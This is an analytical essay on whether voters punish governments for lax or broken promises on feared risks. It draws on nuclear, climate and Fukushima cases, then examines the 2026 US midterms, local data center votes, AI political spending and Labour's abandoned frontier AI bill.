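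The economy was growing strongly by then, which probably mattered more to most of them. Many may also have trusted Reagan to negotiate. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that Americans had consistently opposed agreements that would leave their country weaker than the Soviet Union or rely on the Soviets to police themselves. The movement's reputation had suffered too. In a poll for TIME after the 1982 votes, 32 percent of Americans saw it as a genuine grass-roots drive, while 54 percent thought it consisted mostly of habitual protesters.

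Wittner argues that the movement changed Reagan's policy even though it did not defeat him. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later told Wittner that the White House had seen the movement as a possible threat in the 1984 election and had sent officials around the country to speak against it. In April 1982, shortly after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." In the fall of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

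Reagan's change in rhetoric is good evidence that he feared latent opinion, since it came soon after the movement reached Congress and before he faced reelection. The evidence that the movement produced the later arms treaties is weaker. Reagan signed the first in 1987, when he could not run again and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was eager for disarmament. Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons himself. He never agreed to a freeze, and by 1984 he could run as what Politics Outdoors calls a "born-again arms controller" without having signed an agreement. A government facing worried voters could similarly adopt the language of AI safety and host a summit without regulating its AI companies.

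### The Paris Agreement and the Kyoto Protocol

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. In a Washington Post-ABC News poll taken within days, 59 percent of Americans opposed the decision and 28 percent supported it. But about two-thirds of Republicans were in favor, so much of the opposition came from people unlikely to vote for him anyway. Although leaving abandoned a national commitment, it also fulfilled a promise from his 2016 campaign, which gave voters who value consistency a reason to approve.

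Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect the day after the 2020 election, which he lost by 51 to 47 percent. Climate policy can explain only a small part of that loss. In AP VoteCast, a large survey of that year's voters, about 4 percent named climate change as the most important issue facing the country, compared with about 41 percent for the pandemic and 28 percent for the economy. Most of the 4 percent were Democrats. In 2024 Trump promised to leave the agreement again and won.

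Some researchers think the issue mattered more than its rank suggests. Matthew Burgess and colleagues analyzed surveys of the same voters over several elections and concluded in 2024 that opinions on climate change had a growing effect that favored Democrats and was large enough to have decided the 2020 election. Their model accounted for other attitudes, but views on climate are so closely tied to party and trust in science that their separate effects are hard to isolate. The estimate also covers everything voters associate with climate change, of which the Paris withdrawal was a small part.

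Australia's November 2007 election looks more like punishment. Prime Minister John Howard's conservative government had signed the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier treaty on emissions, but refused to ratify it. In 2006, 68 percent of Australians told the Lowy Institute, a research organization in Sydney, that global warming was a serious problem that required action even at significant cost. Much of the country was in severe drought. The opposition Labor Party, which had promised to ratify Kyoto, won with about 53 percent of the vote after preferences, and Howard lost his seat. The new government ratified the protocol within days of taking office.

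But Howard had been in power for more than 11 years, and interest rates had risen repeatedly since the previous election, including once during the campaign. His government had also passed unpopular laws that weakened protections for workers, and trade unions had campaigned against them for two years. Analyses of the Australian Election Study, a survey of voters after each national election, generally found that the workplace laws mattered more than global warming, though global warming also helped Labor. By the election, both main parties had promised a system for trading emissions permits, so ratifying the Kyoto Protocol was partly symbolic. Howard's refusal to ratify may have added to the size of his defeat, but there is little reason to think that he would have won by ratifying.

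Australia also provides a better example of a broken promise, and in this case the policy was stricter than voters had been led to expect. Before the 2010 election, the Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, said there would be no carbon tax under her government. After the election she needed the Greens' support and introduced a price on carbon, which her opponents called a tax and a lie. Labor replaced her as leader before losing heavily in 2013. The party's leadership quarrels were another major reason for the defeat, and household electricity bills had risen sharply, so the result does not show how much voters were punishing the broken promise rather than the policy itself. But the opposition made the broken promise central to its campaign, which no Australian party had done with Howard's refusal to ratify a treaty.

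Public concern weakened during the same years. By 2012 the share of Australians who told the Lowy Institute they wanted action on global warming even at significant cost had fallen from 68 to 36 percent. The question had always mentioned cost, but people could now see a particular tax and a particular bill. Support for strict AI rules might fall in the same way once voters associated them with a delayed medicine or a lost factory.

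### Fukushima and Baden-Württemberg

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The German state of Baden-Württemberg voted 16 days later. The Christian Democrats (CDU), who had led the state for 58 years, and their coalition partner, the Free Democrats (FDP), lost power to the Greens and the Social Democrats (SPD). Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state.

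Germans were already worried about nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. In a survey three days after it, 70 percent thought a similar catastrophe could happen in Germany, according to Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*. Support for a complete phase-out was 71 percent, only nine points higher than the previous August, but the issue became much more important to voters. Kornelius (2011), in *Die baden-württembergische Landtagswahl vom 27. März 2011*, found that nuclear power was the most important issue in the Baden-Württemberg state election campaign, ahead of a disputed railway project, and that the economy played no role. Stützle (2011), in *Balance of power*, reported that some people who had already voted by mail asked to change their ballots.

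*Green governments* (Potrafke and Wüthrich, 2020) compares polls from just before and after the accident. The table shows the combined support for the two governing parties and for the two opposition parties that replaced them.

| Poll or election | CDU and FDP | Greens and SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Election, March 2006 | 54.9% | 36.9% |
| Poll, February 2010 | 54% | 37% |
| Poll, March 10–12, 2011 | 48% | 43% |
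| Poll, March 14–17, 2011 | 44.5% | 46% |
| Election, March 27, 2011 | 44.3% | 47.3% |

The government led by five points in the poll of March 10–12 but finished three points behind in the election. This eight-point change is close to the 7.5 points in the earlier example of 1,000 voters, where 23 percent weighed the issue heavily. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points for a large party, so the change between any two polls could be partly chance, but the later polls agree with one another and with the result. Some interviews in the March 10–12 poll took place after the accident, so the true effect may have been slightly larger.

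The accident decided the election only because the government was already weak. If the same four points had moved from one side to the other in February 2010, the CDU and FDP would still have led by 50 to 41 percent. They then lost support over the Stuttgart 21 railway project and the new state premier, Stefan Mappus. In September 2010 police used water cannons against people protesting the project, and many were injured. By January 2011 the Greens and the SPD had a majority in the polls, but they lost it as the anger subsided.

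Mappus was also unusually vulnerable on nuclear power. *Sag, wie hältst Du's mit Grün-Rot?* (Blumenberg and Faas, 2017) notes that he had pushed harder than others to reverse Germany's planned phase-out, while the Greens were the traditional opponents of nuclear power, so the accident fitted a conflict voters already knew. According to OSW (2011), a Polish research institute, an election-day survey found that 87,000 former CDU voters and 61,000 former FDP voters chose the Greens. Together they made up about 3 percent of the roughly five million voters, but many of them had probably switched because of the railway or Mappus.

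Rhineland-Palatinate, a neighboring state that voted on the same day, helps separate the accident's effect from that of the political context. AICGS's *A Green Future?* (2011) reports that the Greens won 15.4 percent there, up from under 5 percent in 2006. But their gains came mostly from the SPD, which governed the state and opposed nuclear power. The combined share of the CDU and FDP fell by only one or two points, compared with more than ten in Baden-Württemberg. The accident thus drew attention to the Greens in both states, but right-wing parties lost heavily only where they governed under an unpopular, pro-nuclear leader. Potrafke and Wüthrich also conclude that the accident hardly changed who governed in other states that year.

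The Fukushima accident had a smaller effect across Germany as a whole. Goebel and colleagues used an annual survey of the same households, about half of which happened to be interviewed before the 2011 accident and half after. They compared changes in the two groups' answers and found, in one version of the analysis, that the accident raised the share of people who sympathized with the Greens by 1.7 percentage points. Concern about the environment rose by about a fifth, then fell by about as much after the government passed a law to close all the reactors by 2022.

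That law was a reversal by Chancellor Angela Merkel, whose government had extended the life of the reactors the previous fall. She ordered the oldest ones to close temporarily three days after the accident, but her party still lost power in Baden-Württemberg. *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) examined the effect on national politics, using surveys that asked people to place themselves and the parties on a scale from −5 (close all reactors immediately) to +5 (build more). The public's average fell from about −1 in mid-2010 to below −2, and Christian Democratic supporters moved from a positive to a negative view.

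In May, 72 percent of people did not find the reversal credible, but 60 percent of Christian Democratic supporters did, compared with about 12 percent of opposition supporters. Meyer and Schoen estimated how far the party would have been from its own supporters if it had kept its old position, and concluded that the reversal won no new votes but prevented a considerable loss. The size of that loss is uncertain because the estimate assumes that voters choose partly by the distance between their own position and a party's. Merkel won the next national election easily, in 2013, so a list of defeated governments would omit hers, even though fear of voters had very probably helped to change its policy.

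Replacing a government also did not guarantee the policies its opponents had promised. Potrafke and Wüthrich compared Baden-Württemberg after 2011 with a weighted mix of other German states that had previously followed a similar path. They found no evidence that the Green-led government reduced carbon dioxide emissions or increased overall renewable energy use, and wind power's share fell relative to the comparison states. Some conservationists opposed wind turbines to protect nature and wildlife. Voters who replaced a government for being lax on AI might likewise find that its successor could not agree on the rules.

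### When such issues moved votes

The cases suggest that a feared risk changes votes when the harm is visible, voters can connect it to the government, the parties differ on the issue, and an election follows soon afterward.

| Election | Visible harm | Connection to the government | Difference between parties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1984 | None | Reagan's arms buildup | Clear, though Reagan had softened his language | Two years after the protests peaked |
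| US, 2020 | Gradual | Trump's withdrawal, but not the weather | Clear | Three years after the announcement |
| Australia, 2007 | Drought | Refusal to ratify, but not the drought | Clear on Kyoto, small on emissions trading | During the drought |
| Baden-Württemberg, 2011 | Reactor accident abroad | Mappus's support for nuclear power | Clear | 16 days |

Baden-Württemberg is the only case that met all four conditions, and the only one where researchers can trace a large, sudden shift in votes to the issue. One clear case among a few cannot prove that every condition is necessary, but comparisons within Germany provide some evidence. Rhineland-Palatinate voted on the same day, after the same accident, but its government had not supported nuclear power, and the balance between left and right barely changed. By the 2013 national election, the parties no longer differed much on nuclear power,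 and more than two years had passed since the accident.

A disaster abroad that kills few people can still turn voters against their government. By 2013, the World Health Organization had found no short-term health damage from Fukushima's radiation, and Germany faced almost no risk from tsunamis. But German voters had watched a technology fail in a rich and careful country, and their own state used it too. An AI disaster in one country could therefore endanger a government in another, particularly if the second country used the same companies' systems and its voters recognized AI as the cause.

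Whether voters connect an accident to the government depends on what politicians have visibly done. Mappus had no part in the accident, but six months earlier he had campaigned to keep reactors running. A politician who blocked a bill on AI testing and boasted about it would be similarly exposed to blame, unlike one who had never proposed a bill.

When a disaster happens is mostly a matter of luck, and one that comes well before an election gives the government a chance to change its policy, as Merkel did. If the government adopts the opposition's position on AI safety and its own supporters believe it, voters who wanted stricter rules have less reason to vote it out, though it may relax the new rules when attention moves elsewhere.

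## The 2026 US midterm elections

The elections of November 3, 2026 gave American voters their first large opportunity to punish politicians over AI. President Trump had spent nearly two years promoting the AI industry, and the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that they lost at least seven of their Senate seats and more than two dozen of their House districts. Voters were also angry about data centers, which dozens of communities voted against on the same day. But they had stronger reasons to vote against the Republicans, and few seem to have had catastrophic AI risk in mind.

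### The exit poll

The best evidence of voters' reasons comes from the Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS conducts for several news organizations. ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and the Associated Press all relied on it in 2025 (SSRS, 2025). It combines interviews from the weeks before an election with interviews at polling places, so it covers both early and election-day voters. The 2026 poll included nearly 80,000 interviews, and NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for the full sample.

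In early figures, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Those who answered "crucial" backed Democrats by about two to one.

SSRS adjusts the poll to match the election results once they are known, so early figures can change, as Edwards-Levy (2025) explained in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* when the poll was new. The adjustment would have to be large to matter here. If an early sample were 55 percent Democratic voters and 45 percent Republican voters, and 28 percent of the Democrats and 17 percent of the Republicans called the issue crucial, the total would be 23 percent. Correcting the split to 52 to 48 would lower that total by only about 0.3 points. Later reports are consistent with a small adjustment. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, repeated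 NBC's figures of 23 and 33 percent five days after the election, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that the issue was a major factor for over half of voters.

The outlets also agree that about three-quarters of voters opposed a data center in their own community, but this adds little confidence because they very probably used the same interviews.

AI and data centers mattered less to voters than several other issues. In NBC's figures, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war with Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement, compared with 56 percent for AI and data centers. By these figures, the average voter called almost four of the five issues crucial or major.

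The item's wording is another difficulty. NBC's version is about "AI and data centers," while the Associated Press and CBS describe it as "AI data centers." People worried about rogue AI and people worried about higher electricity bills could both have answered "crucial."

### Why 23 percent and 1 percent can both be true

A survey after the election seemed to contradict the exit poll. Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI ranked last in his firm's survey, with 1 percent of voters naming it as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

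The exit poll asked about each issue separately, as Pew did, while Cygnal apparently asked for a single answer, much as Puck did. A voter who cares about AI but more about prices could therefore call both crucial in the exit poll and name only prices to Cygnal.

A TrueDot.ai experiment shows that question wording alone can make a large difference. In late October, TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters and randomly split them in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to those who said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but this does not explain the 24-point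 gap, because voters were assigned to the two versions at random. The exit poll's question resembles the version without the yes-or-no filter. If a filter reduced its 56 percent by the same proportion, about 32 percent would remain.

| Question | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data centers a crucial or major factor | SSRS Voter Poll | 56% |
| AI and data centers a crucial factor | SSRS Voter Poll | 23% |
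| Data centers influenced vote, asked directly | TrueDot | 57% |
| Data centers influenced vote, asked with a filter | TrueDot | 33% |
| Data centers the most important issue in vote | TrueDot | 3% |
| AI data centers the country's most important issue | NBC News, October | 3% |
| AI drove vote | Cygnal | 1% |

Cygnal is a Republican firm, and many Republicans would prefer to believe that AI did not hurt them. But the NBC News poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) found almost the same thing, as did the summer polls of voters' priorities. The 23 percent in the earlier example of 1,000 voters is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share who weigh the issue heavily. If that share were 3 percent, the government in the example would lose about half a point instead of 3.7.

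The issue could still matter after the election. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. People who did not base their vote on AI may be quite willing to support a politician who regulates it.

### Forty-one votes on data centers

Local ballot measures had much more lopsided results. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta 2026), written for Ballotpedia, lists 41 of them. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40, as voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. Other trackers used slightly different lists. Lundry's has 47 measures, of which the restricting side won 46, with a median vote share of about 77 percent.

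The measures varied widely. Five were complete bans, and 12 were partial bans, some of which applied only to large facilities. Three towns in Maine paused development for six months. Nine measures were only advisory. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent approved a rule requiring developers to provide a financial guarantee before receiving certain tax breaks, but the rule did not ban development.

Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and they were not independent tests of opinion. Four concerned separate pieces of land in the town of Wilmington. The statewide group Conserve Ohio helped more than a dozen communities write their measures, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Ohio also has more than 200 data center projects planned or under construction, the fifth-highest number in the country.

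Many of these communities voted because a project had already angered residents. In Wilmington, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. They overturned all four rezonings by about 80 percent, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed. A town without such a dispute would seldom hold a vote. Lundry's 47 measures attracted about 260,000 votes, fewer than 6 percent of the number cast in Ohio's Senate race. The results are strong evidence about places where developers want to build but much weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

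Voters were also less enthusiastic about general rules. The restricting side averaged 76 percent on measures that used the words "data center" and 64 percent on those that didn't. In Grove City, Ohio, only 55 percent voted to require public votes on large developments. The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Rules for frontier AI are mostly procedures of this kind, so the large majorities against particular buildings may be a poor guide to how people would vote on AI rules.

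Piqua, Ohio, is the clearest example of voters punishing officials. In November 2025 its city commission approved a data center for Meta. A year later, voters banned data centers and removed three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Early returns in WYSO's *Latest 2026 election results for the Miami Valley* (2026) showed 76 or 77 percent support for the recalls and 67 percent for the ban. Some residents may have objected more to how the commissioners handled the project than to the project itself.

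Piqua met every condition for voters to punish officials. Residents knew about the project and which three people had approved it. A recall let them remove those people without voting for another party or giving up a position on prices that they liked. Voters in a national election have none of these advantages when a government neglects AI testing.

### Texas

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had supported data center construction, and Texas now has more than 500 data centers, the second most of any state. According to IBTimes UK's *Gina Hinojosa Ends 31 Years of Republican Control in Texas* (2026), this caused friction in rural communities that had reliably voted for him. His Democratic opponent, the state legislator Gina Hinojosa, accused him in advertisements of "selling out Texas" and serving his billionaire donors.

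Abbott changed course in late summer and ordered the state to stop approving data center permits while an audit examined the centers' effects on the electricity grid and water supplies. Accounts differ on whether he gave the order in August or September. Hinojosa questioned whether he meant it and joined other Democrats in calling for a moratorium until lawmakers could protect residents, according to CBS News' *Hinojosa defeats Abbott, makes history as Texas' first Democratic governor in decades* (2026). Foxhall (2026) reports in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that she wanted the moratorium to last until the state legislature met in January.

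Abbott's change of position is the best evidence from the midterms that politicians feared voters on this issue. Before anyone had voted, the governor gave up part of a policy he had championed, despite having more than $100 million in campaign funds. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, noticed a similar shift by Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro. Mamo had not seen either man's private polling, but growing public resistance is the obvious explanation.

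Hinojosa won by 52.8 to 45.7 percent, according to the preliminary count in Texas Border Business' *Gina Hinojosa Defeats Greg Abbott to Become Texas’ First Latina Governor* (2026). No Democrat had won the office since 1990, and Abbott had won by more than ten points in 2022. In an August poll by the University of Texas at Austin, he had led by 45 to 40 percent, with 10 percent undecided. His final share was almost the same as in August, while hers was nearly 13 points higher. He seems to have kept his declared supporters through the fall but won over very few other people.

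Data centers were one of several possible reasons for Hinojosa's win. She campaigned at least as much on the cost of living and public schools, opposed Abbott's school vouchers, and promised households one-time payments of $1,500. Other Democrats also won statewide, including James Talarico in the Senate race (FOX 4, *Gina Hinojosa's victory in Texas governor's race a historic shift*, 2026), which suggests that something hurt Texas Republicans in general. The political scientist Calvin Jillson said Abbott's only real fault was being "a visible member of Team Red" (Radcliffe, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, 2026).

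Trump offered a different explanation, saying that Abbott would have won if he had not become a "RINO," a Republican in name only, in the preceding six months. If Trump was thinking of the data center pause, he was arguing that Abbott lost votes because of the reversal, not the original policy. Nobody has shown that many Texas Republicans stayed home for that reason. But Abbott, like Chancellor Merkel after Fukushima, had to persuade voters that a late reversal was sincere, and unlike her he had only weeks to do so.

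### Money for and against regulation

Two networks of political funds spent heavily to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from the AI company Anthropic. It is an American group that shares its name with the London consultancy that polled for Politico.

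NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, with two races still uncalled, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These success rates are misleading because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates who were almost certain to win. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. She examined 12 competitive races that the news media had called by the morning after the election and found that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine. Most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

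The AI industry's largest general election bet was in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Funds linked to Leading the Future spent $4 million to $5 million, depending on the account, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024.

Republicans backed by the other side also lost, so her defeat is weak evidence that voters were rejecting the industry. Public First's network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and he then lost the general election. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* notes that Public First's money did better with Democrats than with Republicans. In November, a candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than which AI network paid for the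 ads.

Supporters of regulation did win some notable seats. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who were behind two of the country's broadest state AI laws, both won election to the House with Public First's help. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign and unseated a Republican (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). But he was running in a very good year for Democrats.

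Primaries are more informative because all the candidates belong to the same party. In June, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. His defeat shows that a strong record on frontier AI and plenty of funding do not guarantee a win even in a primary, where a small group of voters who care strongly about one issue should have the most influence. It does not show that voters disliked his law, since they were choosing a candidate rather than voting on the law itself.

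The contest also hurt the industry's network. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and another major donor later distanced himself from the group. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship after supporting state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money.

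### Other reasons for the Republican defeat

Republicans would probably have lost seats even if data centers had not been an issue. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Trump's approval among voters was 38 percent in the early exit poll, on track to be the lowest for any president at a midterm, according to CBS News (2026). Voters were more than twice as likely to say their finances had gotten worse as improved. Most thought that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration enforcement had gone too far and that attacking Iran had been a mistake, according to a separate CBS News (2026) analysis of the exit poll.

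These problems overlap with anger at data centers, which many voters blamed for rising electricity bills. Reason argues that the overlap makes data centers more important, because they fed a general anger about prices. Lundry, by contrast, thinks voters were angry about prices, and data centers were the one cause they could see and vote against. If he is right, a fall in electricity prices would remove much of the pressure on politicians without any change in AI policy.

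Comparing candidates on the same ballot is one way to separate the issue's effect from the national mood. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio," and won by 4.8 points. Other Democrats led by 7.9 points for governor, 3.5 for secretary of state and about one for treasurer, and trailed by 1.6 for auditor, according to the unofficial totals in The Village Reporter's *Current Unofficial Results From The November 3 General Election*. Brown's margin was well within that range. The comparison is rough, because the crypto industry spent against Brown and voters may have blamed every Republican for data centers.

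The nearest thing to a comparison of many races points the same way. Reason describes an analysis of advertising data, posted online the day after the election, in which Democrats who emphasized data centers tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Democrats struggled to stand out on the issue because Republicans had also turned against data centers by then. Democrats in difficult districts, who would have done worse anyway, may also have been more likely to use the issue, but neither explanation is evidence that it won seats.

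Two articles by survey researchers offer more support for the idea that it did, but one relies on broad patterns and the other on a small sample.

CBS News concluded that opposition to data centers helped Democrats, since most opponents voted Democratic. But 62 percent of Republicans also opposed a data center in their community, and most of them still voted Republican. Many supporters of the nuclear freeze similarly voted for Reagan.

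The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) draws on an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, so it is not just that Democrats dislike data centers more. It is still unclear which caused which. Some people may have turned to the Democrats because of data centers, while others may have turned against data centers because Trump praised them.

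### Power bills or catastrophe

Most opponents of data centers gave local or financial reasons. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent of voters chose higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, 15 percent AI harms, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. In a survey reported in The Conversation, people answered in their own words, and 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 percent utility costs. The methods differ, but both surveys suggest that AI itself was the concern of about one person in seven.

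Even that group includes people with other worries. One respondent in the August survey wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale, which is close to the argument for testing frontier systems. Others may have meant chatbots, surveillance or lost jobs. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo that they feared for careers they had just begun. If 15 percent of the voters who called AI and data centers crucial were thinking mainly of AI's harms, they would make up about 3.5 percent of the electorate, and fewer would be thinking of catastrophe. This estimate is rough, because some people may have called the issue crucial without caring about data centers at all.

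Opposition to data centers was also higher when the proposed location was closer. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40 percent opposed building them nationally, 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Someone who wants to slow AI because it might kill everyone has as much reason to oppose a data center in Texas as one down the road, so the 25-point difference between the national and local figures suggests that many people objected to living near one.

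Anxiety about AI may be a larger cause of opposition to data centers than complaints about electricity and water suggest. CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed local data centers, while those who thought AI would help were more open to them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that wider anxieties about AI affect how people see data centers, though he also considered the complaints about electricity and water reasonable. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Explaining that data centers also support services such as Netflix did little to change their minds. Some people may mention water to pollsters because it is easier to explain than a general dread of the technology.

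Even so, politicians could satisfy many of these voters by making developers pay for new power lines, limiting noise and water use, and giving residents a vote, none of which would make frontier AI safer. After the election, a data center group responded to such concerns with a voluntary pledge to be transparent, invest in communities and avoid straining local power and water supplies. Local bans might slow AI development slightly by making computing power harder to obtain, but WVXU reports that Ohio projects already permitted or under construction will largely go ahead. A company could also train a dangerous system in another state.

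Catastrophic risk did come up in the campaign. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat who won decisively, spoke of technology executives who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. He used the warning to attack billionaires, a theme that fit voters' anger about prices and corruption that year. Voters who dislike the people who build AI may be easier to mobilize than voters who fear the technology, and they could support strict rules for frontier systems if politicians presented the rules as a way to restrain the companies.

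## Governments that were lax or broke promises on AI

Since 2024 the British, American and Australian governments have each dropped, delayed or refused rules on AI. Their records are a more specific test of public reaction than the US midterms, in which voters also had prices, war and immigration in mind. If the public punishes governments for being lax on frontier AI, at least one of these three should have lost approval or votes, or changed policy under public pressure. There are few signs of lost support. Policy changes are easier to find, but most followed an AI incident rather than a broken promise.

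### Labour's promise of binding rules

In February 2024, Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, Peter Kyle, said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The party's manifesto later promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models," as quoted by Computer Weekly. Labour then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. This is the clearest case of a broken promise on frontier AI because Labour had the votes to pass almost any bill and no coalition partner to blame for a delay.

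The commitment weakened in stages. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* compares the manifesto with the King's Speeches, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| February 2024, Kyle | A statutory code requiring AI companies to share test data |
| June 2024, manifesto | "Binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models |
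| July 2024, King's Speech | To "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" |
| May 2026, King's Speech | No mention of an AI bill |
| November 2026, hearing in Parliament | International principles first, and no timetable for a bill |

Hansen, writing from the Labour left in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, says the party soon abandoned the pledge in favour of a weaker bill because it hoped deregulation would bring growth.

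Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) had expected any new leader to face pressure to pass the laws in the manifesto, and Burnham said he was "going to work to the 2024 manifesto," according to Full Fact's *Government Tracker*. But at the Labour conference that autumn, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer replied that Narayan was overstating the law, since developers who train on unlicensed material risk a lawsuit but do not face a ban (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Snyder and Borghard found that leaders in military crises used a similar excuse, claiming that a smaller step had already fulfilled their threat.

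The government could still keep part of the promise. In October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the challenges of AI. The next general election need not take place until 2029, so ministers can describe the promise as late, which makes it harder for opponents to say when Labour broke it.

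### What the missing bill has cost Labour

AI can explain very little of Labour's loss of support since the election. The party won about 34 percent of the vote in July 2024, and by the end of 2025 most polls put it at around 20 percent or less. Only 3 percent of adults mentioned AI or technology in the August 2026 Ipsos survey. Even if all of them had voted Labour and then left over the missing bill, they would account for only about a fifth of the 14-point fall. The real share must be far smaller, because many of them never voted Labour and some probably like the government's approach.

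The promise does not seem to have played a part in Starmer's departure either. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as calling AI a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office. That would be odd if his party had changed leaders partly over AI.

The bill's absence may also have hurt Labour a little indirectly. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, tracks 95 of the government's pledges, and a voter who thinks Labour cannot be trusted may be reacting to many disappointments at once. Each broken pledge adds to a reputation for breaking promises, even among people who could not name any of them. This is a real penalty for inconsistency, but nobody could separate AI's contribution from the rest.

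Most of the open objections came from politicians and specialists. In September more than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. The government rejected that approach but said it was exploring other measures. When Narayan promised stronger protections in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee criticized the lack of any legislative framework for frontier AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18. The ten gaps it identified included the lack of powers to see models before release, to require incident reports and to halt a deployment. Seven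 of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, belong to Labour, the governing party.

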